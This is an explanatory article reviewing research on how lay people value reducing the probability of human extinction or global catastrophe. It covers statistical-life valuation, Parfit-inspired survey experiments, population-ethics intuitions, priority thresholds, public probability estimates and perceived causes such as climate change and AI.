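# How Lay People Value Reducing the Probability of Human Extinction or Global Catastrophe

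## What does it mean to value a smaller chance of catastrophe?

Research on how lay people value protection from human extinction and global catastrophe spans psychology, economics and opinion polling. Extinction means the death of all humans. A global catastrophe kills or harms a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who may recover. Researchers describe an asteroid impact, a pandemic, a nuclear war or a disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI), and ask members of the public how bad it would be, how urgently governments should prevent it, or what they would pay to make it less likely. Hardly any real measure removes such a risk entirely. A better telescope finds more of the dangerous asteroids, for example, but some chance of an impact remains. It is therefore important to know how people value a reduction in probability that leaves some risk. Most of the evidence consists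 of answers to hypothetical questions, and much of it comes from the United States and Britain.

### Badness, priority and payment

A judgment of badness compares outcomes as if they had already happened, so probability plays no part. A priority ranking compares prevention with other uses of public attention and money, and it depends on how likely people think the disaster is and whether they think anything would help. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up for a stated benefit. When the benefit is a reduction in the probability of disaster, that amount should depend heavily on the size of the reduction.

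A person can score high on one of these measures and low on another without being confused. A woman who considers extinction worse than any other event may still rank preventing it below cheaper housing, because she thinks extinction is unlikely or doubts that a government could stop it. She may give only a few dollars to a telescope program that lowers the chance of an asteroid impact from two in a million to one in a million, because the reduction is so small. Her neighbor may not care about future generations, and so think extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people now alive, yet pay a good deal for the same program because his own life and his children's are at stake. A poll in which most people call extinction the worst possible outcome is therefore weak evidence of what they would pay for any particular program to prevent it.

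### The value of a statistical life

Economists have worked out willingness to pay most fully for ordinary risks of death. *Valuing Pathogenic Risk*, a paper on food poisoning by Shogren, Stamland and colleagues, gives the example of a person who would pay $6 to lower a risk of death from four in a million to one in a million. Dividing the $6 by the reduction in risk, three in a million, gives $2 million, which is called the value of a statistical life.

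The term "value of a statistical life" makes more sense for a group than for one person. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a web page of the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. The group would then have one fewer death on average, and its members would together pay $10 million for that. Nobody in the example has priced a known person's life or said how much money they would accept to die.

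American agencies use such figures to weigh regulations. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. But Borunda (2026) reported in *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits ...* that the EPA had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain.

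Some estimates of how much people value safety come from their behavior, such as the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs or what households spend on smoke detectors. But people can't buy a lower chance of extinction, and no job pays extra for accepting a higher one. Researchers therefore use contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what they would pay for a described good that has no market.

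The economist Jerry Hausman titled his critique of the method "From dubious to hopeless". Shogren and colleagues report a common complaint that respondents risk no money and face no binding budget. In a small college town, researchers offered people a choice between ordinary chicken breasts and breasts irradiated against germs, in a survey, a laboratory market and a real shop. When the irradiated meat cost the same or less, more people accepted it in the survey and the laboratory than in the shop, though the settings agreed better when it cost more. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo (2017), in *Peeling back the onion*, surveyed 1,000 French adults about paying for food grown with safer pesticides. Their statistical analysis put 29 percent of the responses in a group whose estimated payments greatly exceeded income. A dollar figure from a survey on extinction deserves at least as much suspicion,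 since respondents have even less experience of paying to reduce that risk.

### Why payment should be nearly proportional

The pattern among the amounts can be informative even if the absolute amounts are unreliable. Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, makes a precise prediction about that pattern.

Suppose a person has wealth *w* and faces a probability *p* of dying this year. Her wealth is worth *u*(*w*) to her if she lives and *v*(*w*) if she dies; *v* is lower, but money may still count for something then because she has heirs. A measure lowers her risk by *r*. The most she would pay for it, *m*, is the sum that leaves her exactly as well off with the measure as without:

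$$(1-p+r)\,u(w-m) + (p-r)\,v(w-m) = (1-p)\,u(w) + p\,v(w)$$

Now let the cut be tiny. It moves a probability *r* from death to life, which is worth *r* times (*u* − *v*). Each dollar she pays costs her *u*′ if she lives and *v*′ if she dies, where the primes stand for the worth of one more dollar in each case. On average a dollar therefore costs her (1 − *p*)*u*′ + *pv*′. At the most she would pay, the gain and the cost are equal, so her willingness to pay per unit of risk is:

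$$\frac{dm}{dr} = \frac{u - v}{(1-p)\,u' + p\,v'}$$

This ratio is her value of a statistical life, and it does not depend on the size of the cut, so for small cuts she would pay roughly a fixed rate times the cut. At $10 million per statistical life, a cut of 1 in 10,000 is worth about $1,000 to her and a cut of 2 in 10,000 about $2,000. The second figure should be slightly lower, because she is poorer after paying the first $1,000, but the difference is too small for any survey to detect.

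Baseline risk, the probability of the disaster before anyone acts, hardly matters at this scale. Raising *p* from 1 to 2 in 10,000 changes the denominator by at most about one part in 10,000. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo add that payment should rise with wealth and can never exceed it, and they use the whole set of predictions to test whether survey answers can count as valuations. Near-proportionality requires only that a person respond roughly linearly to small changes in probability, not that she satisfy all of expected utility theory. It would fail for someone who ignores any reduction smaller than the size she considers meaningful.

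Scope sensitivity is how much the value people state rises with the size of the benefit. It is weak if the value rises at all, and strong if it rises nearly in proportion. *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001) tested for the two separately. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) cites a review in which fewer than 20 percent of 405 studies passed even the test for weak sensitivity.

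### Where a consistent person departs from proportionality

For large enough cuts in risk, multiplying the value of a life by the change in risk must stop working, because people have limited money and each further dollar is harder to give up than the last. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies a $10 million value of life by a 1 percent risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. He points out that the payment buys all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more, and that it could be spread over the 10 or 20 years in which the risk might materialize.

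Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the high-payment effect. In one example, a person with wealth of 50 units faces a 25 percent risk of death and can lower it to 18.75 percent. The formula for tiny cuts values this reduction at about 20 units, but the exact value is 15.7. With the same utilities, a cut half as large is worth about 8.8, so doubling the cut raises payment by a factor of less than 1.8. Payment still rises, and under the model a consistent person would not offer the same sum for a small cut and a much larger one. It is therefore fair to test whether people pay more for larger cuts (weak sensitivity), but not whether they pay proportionally more (strong sensitivity).

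A high baseline risk increases how much people are willing to pay to reduce it, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "dead-anyway" effect. People close to death have little reason to save their money, since they will probably not live to use it. The usual example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Removing one bullet of four lowers the chance of death by one sixth, as does removing the only bullet. A consistent person should pay more in the four-bullet case, but most people feel that removing the only bullet is worth more.

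The certainty effect is the extra weight people give to a change that makes an outcome certain or impossible. For example, cutting a risk of death from 10 percent to zero seems worth more to them than cutting it from 30 to 20 percent. Zero-risk bias is a stronger pattern, in which people prefer eliminating one risk to making a larger cut that leaves some risk. A person with this bias would rather eliminate a 1 percent risk than cut a 10 percent risk to 5 percent, though the larger cut prevents five times as much expected harm if the two disasters are equally bad.

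This makes it hard for survey designers to choose which risk reductions to ask about. Theory predicts that people will value tiny reductions nearly in proportion to their size, but few people have an intuitive sense of 1 in 100,000. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues cite evidence that people understand cancer risks better, and still recall them better three weeks later, when the numbers are around 1 in 100 than when they are around 1 in 1,000. Reductions of whole percentage points are easier to grasp, but a less-than-proportional response to them may be economically rational. Studies of extinction often use percentages, so a reader has to check the size of the risk before calling it irrational that people value large and small reductions about the same.

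Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, conjectured that as a risk becomes very small, willingness to pay to avoid it falls faster than its probability, so people might ask for no compensation for bearing a minuscule risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, rejects adjusting for this, arguing that a human life is worth no less when the threat to it is unlikely. Posner was guessing how people behave, while the article addresses how a court should count the loss, so both could be right. In that case, surveys of tiny extinction risks would find less concern than the stakes warrant.

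### Why a shared risk is different

The model so far concerns one person's private risk, but an asteroid defense protects everyone, including people who pay nothing toward it. A respondent who thinks the payment is a voluntary donation may name a low figure and hope that others will cover the cost, which economists call free riding. A vote on a tax that binds everyone removes most of that temptation, so the form of payment can change the answer even when the benefit stays the same. Politics has a related problem. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that small benefits per person, spread over a large group, tend to get too little weight because such groups are hard to organize.

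Concern for others should raise what people will pay to reduce a shared risk, and the EPA says people are often willing to pay more when a measure lowers other people's risks along with their own. But road safety surveys have often found that people would pay more for a private device than for a public measure that reduces their own risk by the same amount. One explanation is free riding. Another is that people who care about their neighbors' overall welfare, not just their safety, also consider the tax those neighbors would have to pay. Messer, Poe and Schulze (2008) ran laboratory votes in which participants could lose real money, and found strong evidence of this broader concern but little of concern for others' safety alone. In 2011 the EPA Science Advisory Board judged the evidence too limited to adjust official values for altruism in either direction. A value of a statistical life estimated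 from wages or car safety is therefore an unreliable guide to what people would pay for protection shared by everyone in the world.

In the model of private willingness to pay, money keeps some value after death because heirs can use it. Extinction leaves no heirs, so *v*′ falls to zero. It also increases the loss *u* − *v* for anyone who cares about a child or a friend, since they would die too. Both changes raise willingness to pay, the second probably by much more.

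The value of preventing extinction also depends on whether future lives are counted. *The Black Hole Case* first prices extinction at $5 million for each of the six billion people then alive, or $30 quadrillion. If the $5 million is read as a value of a statistical life, each person would pay $5 to lower their chance of death by one in a million, or $30 billion in total. Because this leaves out future lives, the article then uses a value of $129,000 for each year of human life. With a steady population of six billion, every further year of human existence adds about $774 trillion to the loss. In Jones's main estimates, which count only the interests of people now alive, spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on AI risk is worthwhile in most scenarios. He includes any value these people place on future generations as an additional term.

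Both calculations use what people pay to avoid ordinary dangers to estimate what protection from extinction ought to be worth, without asking anyone about extinction. Asking people what they would pay for that protection wouldn't show how much they value future people either, because a respondent who offers $50 for an asteroid shield may be thinking only of her own family. To find out whether people consider the end of humanity a loss beyond the deaths themselves, researchers have to ask how bad extinction would be compared with a disaster that some people survive.

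## Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, since that difference includes nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between 99 and 100 percent was "very much greater". People who share his view find extinction uniquely bad.

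Parfit's reason was that extinction would cut off a very long future. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If the whole possible history of civilization lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. He expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to losing the happiness of everyone who could have lived. Other people care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress toward a just world, and they would object to losing future achievements in these areas. So a person can find extinction uniquely bad without thinking that it's good to bring more happy people into the world.

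### Testing Parfit's prediction

Parfit gave no evidence about what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, seem to have been the first to collect any. They began by asking 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 143 (78 percent) said bad. On seven-point scales, participants gave average ratings of 5.6 for how bad it would be and 6.0 for the need to prevent it.

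*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat less agreement. Between 66 and 70 percent of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Another 7 to 9 percent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The question offered a neutral answer, which may explain why fewer people chose "bad".

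In the main experiment by Schubert and colleagues, participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100 percent. The researchers then asked only those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They had dropped the word "peace" because of its pleasant associations, and nuclear war because they saw no reason to name a cause. They lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 percent to make recovery more believable.

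The lower toll also makes it easier to find extinction uniquely bad. Let *D* be the badness of the deaths of everyone now alive, and *F* the badness of losing humanity's future. Suppose that the badness of deaths is proportional to their number and that humanity is sure to recover from the smaller catastrophe. The step to near-extinction then adds 0.8*D* to the badness, and the final step adds 0.2*D* + *F*. The final step is greater only if *F* is more than 0.6*D*. With Parfit's 99 percent, *F* would have to be more than 0.98*D*. Even with the lower toll, someone who considers the lost future half as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive should answer that the step to near-extinction is greater.

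As Parfit predicted, most people did not find extinction uniquely bad, even in a version of his comparison that favored his own view that it is. In the British control group, 213 of 257 participants ranked the outcomes as expected, and 50 of those 213 (23 percent) found extinction uniquely bad. The share was 19 percent in an American sample and 37 percent among students at the University of Oxford.

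Schubert and colleagues suspected that people feel strongly for the victims of a catastrophe and that they fail to think about what happens afterwards. To test this, they randomly assigned other participants to altered versions of the task. In the animals version, the catastrophe kills zebras instead of people. In the sterilization version, it leaves 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children but kills nobody. The salience version keeps the original outcomes and adds a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. The utopia version describes a very long and extremely good future that humanity will enjoy unless it goes extinct.

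The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Animals | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not tested | not tested |
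| Sterilization | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not tested | not tested |
| Salience | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

All four altered versions raised the share significantly in Britain. In the United States, the sterilization version narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.059). The gap between the two countries on that version, 47 versus 29 percent, is hard to attribute to chance, and the reason is unclear. Some of the test statistics reported for the British sample don't match the counts, but recalculating them makes the effects of the animals and utopia versions look stronger.

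The last column of the table comes from people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Existential risk covers extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential. Schubert and colleagues recruited these participants through the effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and take their answers as a sign that the task measures something related to real-world behavior. That is plausible, but the sample had only 71 people, and the 86 percent figure is based on 28 of them. The true share could easily be 70 percent or 94 percent. Many people in these circles have also met Parfit's argument before, so the result can't show whether participants took up the cause because they found extinction uniquely bad or came to that view afterward.

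### What the altered versions change

The researchers chose zebras because their extinction would hardly affect humans, unlike that of pigs or dogs. If people feel less for each zebra than for each person but still care about the species, more of them should consider the final step greater when the victims are zebras, and more did. But people have long heard that losing a species is a special kind of tragedy, and they may apply this idea from conservation to zebras without ever having thought of applying it to humanity. The result therefore fits both the theory that people normally focus on the victims and a simple habit of treating animal species as precious.

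The sterilization version is a better test because the species that disappears is still humanity. It doubled the share of Britons who found the final step, from near-extinction to extinction, greater. Yet 53 percent of Britons and 71 percent of Americans still found the step to near-extinction greater, even though the catastrophe killed nobody. They may have been thinking of other victims, such as people who wanted children and could no longer have them. If everyone is sterile, the last generation also grows old with nobody to look after it, so participants who worry about that generation could find the final step greater for reasons unrelated to humanity's long-term future.

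The salience version leaves the deaths alone and points out that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survive, but has no future if everyone dies. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiments, said that this text added no real information and only highlighted inferences that participants could have made for themselves. However, some participants may have doubted that a world could recover after losing four people in five, and such doubts make a large difference to the arithmetic. Let *q* be the probability of recovery. Near-extinction now carries a probability 1 − *q* of losing the future too, so its expected cost is 0.8*D* + (1 − *q*)*F*. The final step is greater only if:

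$$(2q-1)F > 0.6D$$

If humanity has an 80 percent chance of recovering from the smaller catastrophe, a consistent person would find extinction uniquely bad only if she thought losing the future was worse than the deaths of everyone alive. If the chance is 50 percent or less, she would never find extinction uniquely bad, no matter how much she valued the future, because the smaller catastrophe already causes at least half of the expected loss of the future. Some people in the control group may have cared a great deal about the future and expected the smaller catastrophe to ruin it. Schubert acknowledged that doubts about recovery might be part of the explanation.

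The utopia version changes several things at once. Participants read that humanity will recover to its original size and have a very long future that is "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The description of extinction also differs, mentioning that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. Schubert and colleagues infer that telling people the future will be extraordinarily good makes them more likely to find extinction uniquely bad than just reminding them of the future does. But the rise from 50 to 77 percent in Britain could also come from the guarantee of recovery or the mention of lost culture. Researchers would have to vary these one at a time to separate their effects.

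Schubert himself called the utopia text a very strong manipulation and thought a weaker one might persuade fewer people. The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public evaluations of research, asked in a brief assessment whether the text was "a bit like leading the witness". It is, if the aim is to learn what people think about the actual future. The text is more useful for testing whether people reject Parfit's argument on principle, and most evidently don't, at least when a survey gives them his assumptions.

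### Neglect, indifference or pessimism

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate death and suffering and neglect the long-term consequences. But perhaps people do think about the future and don't believe it is bad when possible people never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people", a view philosophers now call the intuition of neutrality. In a paper submitted shortly before his death in 2017, Parfit discussed people who wouldn't think it bad if human history ended because there were no future people. Some of them are pessimists about life, while others think most lives are worth living but hold that one outcome can't be worse than another unless it is worse for someone.

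Someone who is neutral about possible lives should not change their answer when reminded that such lives are possible. Yet the reminder raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. Some participants may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. If not, the increase is good evidence that a fifth to a quarter of participants had neglected something they cared about. It is much weaker evidence of neglect among the half of British participants and three fifths of Americans who read the reminder and still considered the step to near-extinction greater than the step from there to extinction, since they can hardly have overlooked the future.

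*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) also tested neutrality, more directly. The researchers asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy overall, and to rate how much better or worse it would be with one more person, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.1 for adding an extremely happy person, 4.2 for a person with a neutral life and 3.1 for an extremely unhappy person. The researchers concluded that people don't regard creating new people as neutral, both from this study and from a second one in which the initial world was either empty or held ten billion people.

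Other results suggest a weaker preference. In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, participants rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average rating was 4.5 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. People who gave higher ratings were only slightly more likely to find extinction bad (a correlation of 0.22). Caviola and colleagues describe a survey by the economist Dean Spears in which fewer than half of participants (46 percent) thought a larger population was better than a smaller one whose members lived equally excellent lives.

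In Reinstein's summary of two expert evaluations of *Population ethical intuitions* for The Unjournal, one evaluator had only weak confidence that people reject neutrality, and expected people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. The other objected that an average of differing moral positions may not describe anyone's view. An average of 5.1 could come from a group in which many people are neutral and others think a new happy life is wonderful.

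People might also value future lives, but less than present ones. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) describe a general tendency for moral regard to shrink when people consider the future. That would be enough to explain the control group's answers, because *F* could be far above zero and still be less than 0.6*D*.

Coleman and colleagues gave participants a list of possible reasons why extinction would be good or bad. Participants most strongly endorsed three reasons why it would be bad: the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered extinction bad even without any suffering. Concern for the immediate victims alone would not explain these answers.

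Pessimism about the future is harder to assess. Schubert said that participants in an early study expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, and he thought this might be a key reason they gave extinction so little weight. Participants in the published study, however, expected it to be about as good or slightly better (4.5 on a scale where 4 means as good as today). Those who expected a better future also tended to consider extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). This is consistent with people caring about how future lives will go, but a general fondness for humanity could also lead someone to give high answers to both questions.

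### Does reflection change the answer?

All participants in the British and American experiments also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Those who scored higher were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people may be more inclined toward Parfit's view when they think carefully than when they rely on intuition.

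The relationship is weak. The coefficients imply that each extra point on the test was associated with about 16 percent higher odds of finding extinction uniquely bad in Britain and 23 percent higher odds in the United States. At the British rate, if 25 percent of one group found extinction uniquely bad, about 28 percent of a group scoring one point higher would. The paper reports a much larger odds ratio for Britain, 1.6, which doesn't match its own coefficient.

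A correlation also can't show that reflection changed anyone's mind. High scorers tend to be better with numbers and may differ in education or in what they have read. The analysis combined all the versions of the task, so people who read carefully may have taken in more of the reminder or the utopia text. To test whether reflection changes people's answers, researchers would have to prompt only some participants to reflect. Caviola and colleagues did this with a different question and found that the prompt strengthened people's preference for populations with more total welfare. Their result makes it more credible that reflection matters here too, but nobody seems to have tried the same test with Parfit's three outcomes.

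### How far to trust the percentages

The researchers asked the key question only of participants who gave the expected ranking, so the percentages exclude everyone else. Participants did the ranking after reading the altered texts, so the texts could affect who remained. In Britain, the share who gave the expected ranking ranged from 78 percent in the salience version to 90 percent in the animals version. The pattern still holds if everyone who did the ranking is counted and those who gave another order are treated as not finding extinction uniquely bad. The British figures then become 19 percent for the control version, 39 percent for salience and 67 percent for utopia.

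The Oxford control group is more troubling, because 34 of its 99 students did not give the expected ranking. In his talk, Schubert said that about 10 percent of participants gave such answers, and that online surveys always produce a few responses that are hard to understand. That explanation is less convincing for a third of a group of Oxford students. Some may have thought that the survivors of near-extinction would be worse off than the dead, or that the planet would be better without people. If so, the filter removed some of the students who disagreed most with Parfit, and 37 percent overstates the group's support for his view.

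Because the choice was forced, participants also couldn't say that the two differences were equal, or how much greater one was. Someone who thinks the final step is nearly as bad as the step to near-extinction gives the same answer as someone who thinks the final step adds almost no harm. Their views would have very different implications for how much to spend on preventing extinction in particular.

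The Unjournal also doubted whether quick hypothetical choices by participants recruited online through Prolific represent the views of the general public. Only 35 percent of the British sample were women. In a blog post with the same title as the 2019 paper, Schubert called lay views on the badness of extinction "relatively unstable" and suggested that most people haven't thought much about the subject. So 23 percent of people agree with Parfit when asked his question without added context, and a few extra sentences can double that share.

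No one seems to have published an independent replication of the two-step task since 2019. Coleman and colleagues repeated only the simpler question of whether extinction is bad. ORI plans nationally representative surveys on extinction, which may provide better samples, as part of *The End of the World*, a project that runs from 2025 to 2028 with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The project's summary describes the existing literature as "scanty".

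### Valuing the survival of humanity itself

People may want humanity to continue for reasons beyond the happiness of the people who would live. In a research poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare two possible histories. In one, the population is a million for 300,000 years, and in the other it is a billion for 300 years. Both contain 300 billion years of human life, with the same total number of people and the same happiness. Someone who cared only about total happiness would be indifferent, but participants preferred the longer history.

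A preference for continuation could help explain the answers about zebras. Many people want zebras to exist, though few have a view on how many happy zebras there should be. Such a preference would also make lay opinion closer to that of the people in Parfit's account who care about what humanity achieves over time than to that of his utilitarians.

However, this comparison may be flawed, because participants could prefer the longer history just to avoid a larger and earlier disaster. Coleman and colleagues later found that most people picture extinction as a catastrophe full of suffering that kills everyone alive. If participants pictured it this way, they would have seen the short history as ending with a billion deaths in 300 years, and the long one with a million deaths in the remote future. Describing a peaceful end to both histories would rule out this explanation.

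Some people also don't expect humanity to have a long future that a catastrophe could cut short. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports on surveys of more than 3,400 Americans and Canadians by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly a third of the 1,409 people in the national US sample believed the world would end within their lifetime. Respondents also disagreed about whether the end would ultimately be good or bad. People who believed the end was near and caused by humans supported more extreme action against global threats, while those who believed divine forces controlled it were less likely to support preventive measures.

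## How high does preventing extinction rank among public priorities?

*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin, reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and wanted far more resources to go toward it, but they saw it as one of several important issues. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent, while participants thought the chance would have to be around 30 percent for prevention to be the very highest priority.

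The researchers also tried to change these priorities with reasoned arguments, which had little effect. In experiments by Schubert and colleagues, by contrast, a short reminder about the long-term future raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad by more than 20 percentage points. Both results make sense if priorities depend partly on things that arguments about the future don't address, such as what else the money could achieve.

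### What a 30 percent threshold means

The gap between 5 and 30 percent looks like a mistake to anyone who multiplies probability by loss. If eight billion people are alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. That is over three times the toll of a disease certain to kill 120 million people over the century unless someone acts. By this calculation, preventing extinction would rank above stopping the disease once the probability of extinction passed 1.5 percent.

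Another person might treat any danger less than 30 percent likely as something that won't happen, and give full weight to anything more likely than that. The table shows which problem each person would put first.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths from extinction | First priority if she multiplies | First priority with a step at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | Disease | Disease |
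| 5% | 400 million | Extinction | Disease |
| 29% | 2.32 billion | Extinction | Disease |
| 31% | 2.48 billion | Extinction | Extinction |

They would also disagree about which protective measures are worthwhile. The person who multiplies calculates that lowering the chance of extinction from 5 to 1 percent prevents 320 million expected deaths, twice as many as lowering it from 31 to 29 percent. The person with the step sees no benefit in the first measure and an enormous one in the second.

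However, naming a threshold doesn't prove that someone thinks in steps, because a person who multiplies has a threshold too. Let *R* be the loss from the most serious rival problem and *L* the loss from extinction. A given sum of money would remove a fraction *a* of the first loss or a fraction *b* of the second. Spending it on extinction does more good once the probability of extinction passes

$$p^* = \frac{aR}{bL}$$

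If the money is equally effective against both problems, a threshold of 30 percent means the rival problem is 30 percent as bad as extinction. In deaths, that would be 2.4 billion, or 32 million a year for 75 years, about half of all deaths worldwide each year. Hardly anyone can believe a single problem kills that many people, though some may count poverty or suffering as a large additional harm.

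The threshold is easier to defend if money does more against the competing problem than against extinction. Suppose $10 billion would save 1 percent of the disease's victims, or 1.2 million people, but would reduce the chance of extinction by only 1/2,000 of its current level. If that chance is 5 percent, the reduction prevents 200,000 expected deaths, so the disease should come first. The two uses of the money would prevent equal numbers of expected deaths if the chance of extinction were exactly 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to believe that money would do more against the disease, because people know roughly how a hospital saves lives and few could say how a government would prevent extinction.

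A pure step also fits badly with the finding that people want greatly increased resources for prevention when they think the chance is 5 percent. They evidently give some weight to probabilities well below the threshold. They might still give those probabilities far too little weight, or their concern might jump at some point. To find out, researchers could tell separate groups that the chance is 1, 5, 20 or 40 percent and ask each how much to spend. The two medians don't show whether either is true, or how many people already think the risk exceeds their own threshold.

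### How likely people think extinction is

The 5 percent estimate is common. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 survey by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked 395 American online workers to type in the chance of extinction over three periods. The median answers were 1 percent for 50 years, 5 percent for 100 years and 20 percent for 500 years. The means were much higher (8, 16 and 29 percent) because a minority gave very large numbers. Thirteen percent of respondents put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50 percent or more, and 20 percent put it at zero.

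Schubert and colleagues cite two other surveys in which a slight majority thought humanity would not go extinct, and most of the remaining respondents expected it to survive for at least 500 more years.

Half of the 2018 sample read about humans "going extinct" and half about humans being "wiped out", and their answers did not differ significantly. The answer options seem to matter more. In 2013, Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and 24 percent put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50 percent or more. The survey labeled its lowest option, 1 in 100, "No chance, almost no chance" and 2 in 10 a "slight possibility". If people generally read percentages this way, the 30 percent threshold may just be the point at which extinction stops sounding like a slight possibility.

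Identical questions can produce very different medians. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys in which six of the 18 possible answers were below 1 percent. Two samples of more than 200 people received the same wording, but their medians were 1 percent and 0.00001 percent. This could happen if about half of people choose one of the tiny options, since a few extra respondents on either side would then move the median a long way.

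The most extreme example comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was again 5 percent. In a follow-up, the institute gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million.

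With eight billion people alive, the first answer implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530 deaths. Someone who judges problems by expected deaths should consider extinction one of the world's greatest problems on the first answer and a very minor one on the second. The examples probably lowered people's answers, because several were extremely improbable. But a percentage scale probably raises answers, because people rarely use decimals and 1 percent feels like the lowest possible answer.

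People also generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). People with the same level of worry might therefore give a lower probability when answering in odds. That could explain a modest difference between the formats, but surely not a 750,000-fold one.

Specialists' answers are closer to the public's percentages than to its odds. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in a 2022 tournament, experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6 percent. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, was 1 percent. The experts' closeness to the public's percentages doesn't show that ordinary people hold a considered belief in a 5 percent chance. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in the 80,000 Hours interview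 *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that most evidence on how to elicit forecasts comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20 and 80 percent.

Participants in the 2018 survey were surprisingly confident, with a median confidence of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 for the 50-year estimate and 65 for the 100-year one. Yet 49 of them volunteered that they rarely or never thought about extinction. A person can be confident that extinction is very unlikely without having a view on whether that means one in a hundred or one in a million. This is a serious problem for the comparison between 5 and 30 percent. The comparison shows that people think extinction would have to be much more likely to become the top priority, but the factor of six could change if researchers asked both questions in odds.

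### What people expect to cause it

British adults name climate change most often as a likely cause of human extinction. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, they estimated that 58 percent of people would mention climate change, 42 percent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics, 25 percent cosmic events such as asteroids, and 9 percent AI.

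YouGov had asked a similar question in 2023 but let people pick up to three causes from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, ahead of climate change with 38 percent, pandemics with 29 percent, asteroids with 20 percent and AI with 17 percent. Most of these figures are lower than in the open survey, partly because YouGov's respondents picked about two causes on average, while nearly everyone in the open survey wrote three. The exceptions are nuclear war and AI. The open survey counted mentions of war in general separately from nuclear weapons, which may explain the difference for nuclear war. To explain the difference for AI, Elsey and Moss suggest that people find the danger plausible once someone mentions it, or that they worry about looking silly if they raise it themselves. Unprompted mentions of AI may also have grown. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is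 now aware of AI xrisk* reports a figure of 24 percent in a later American sample.

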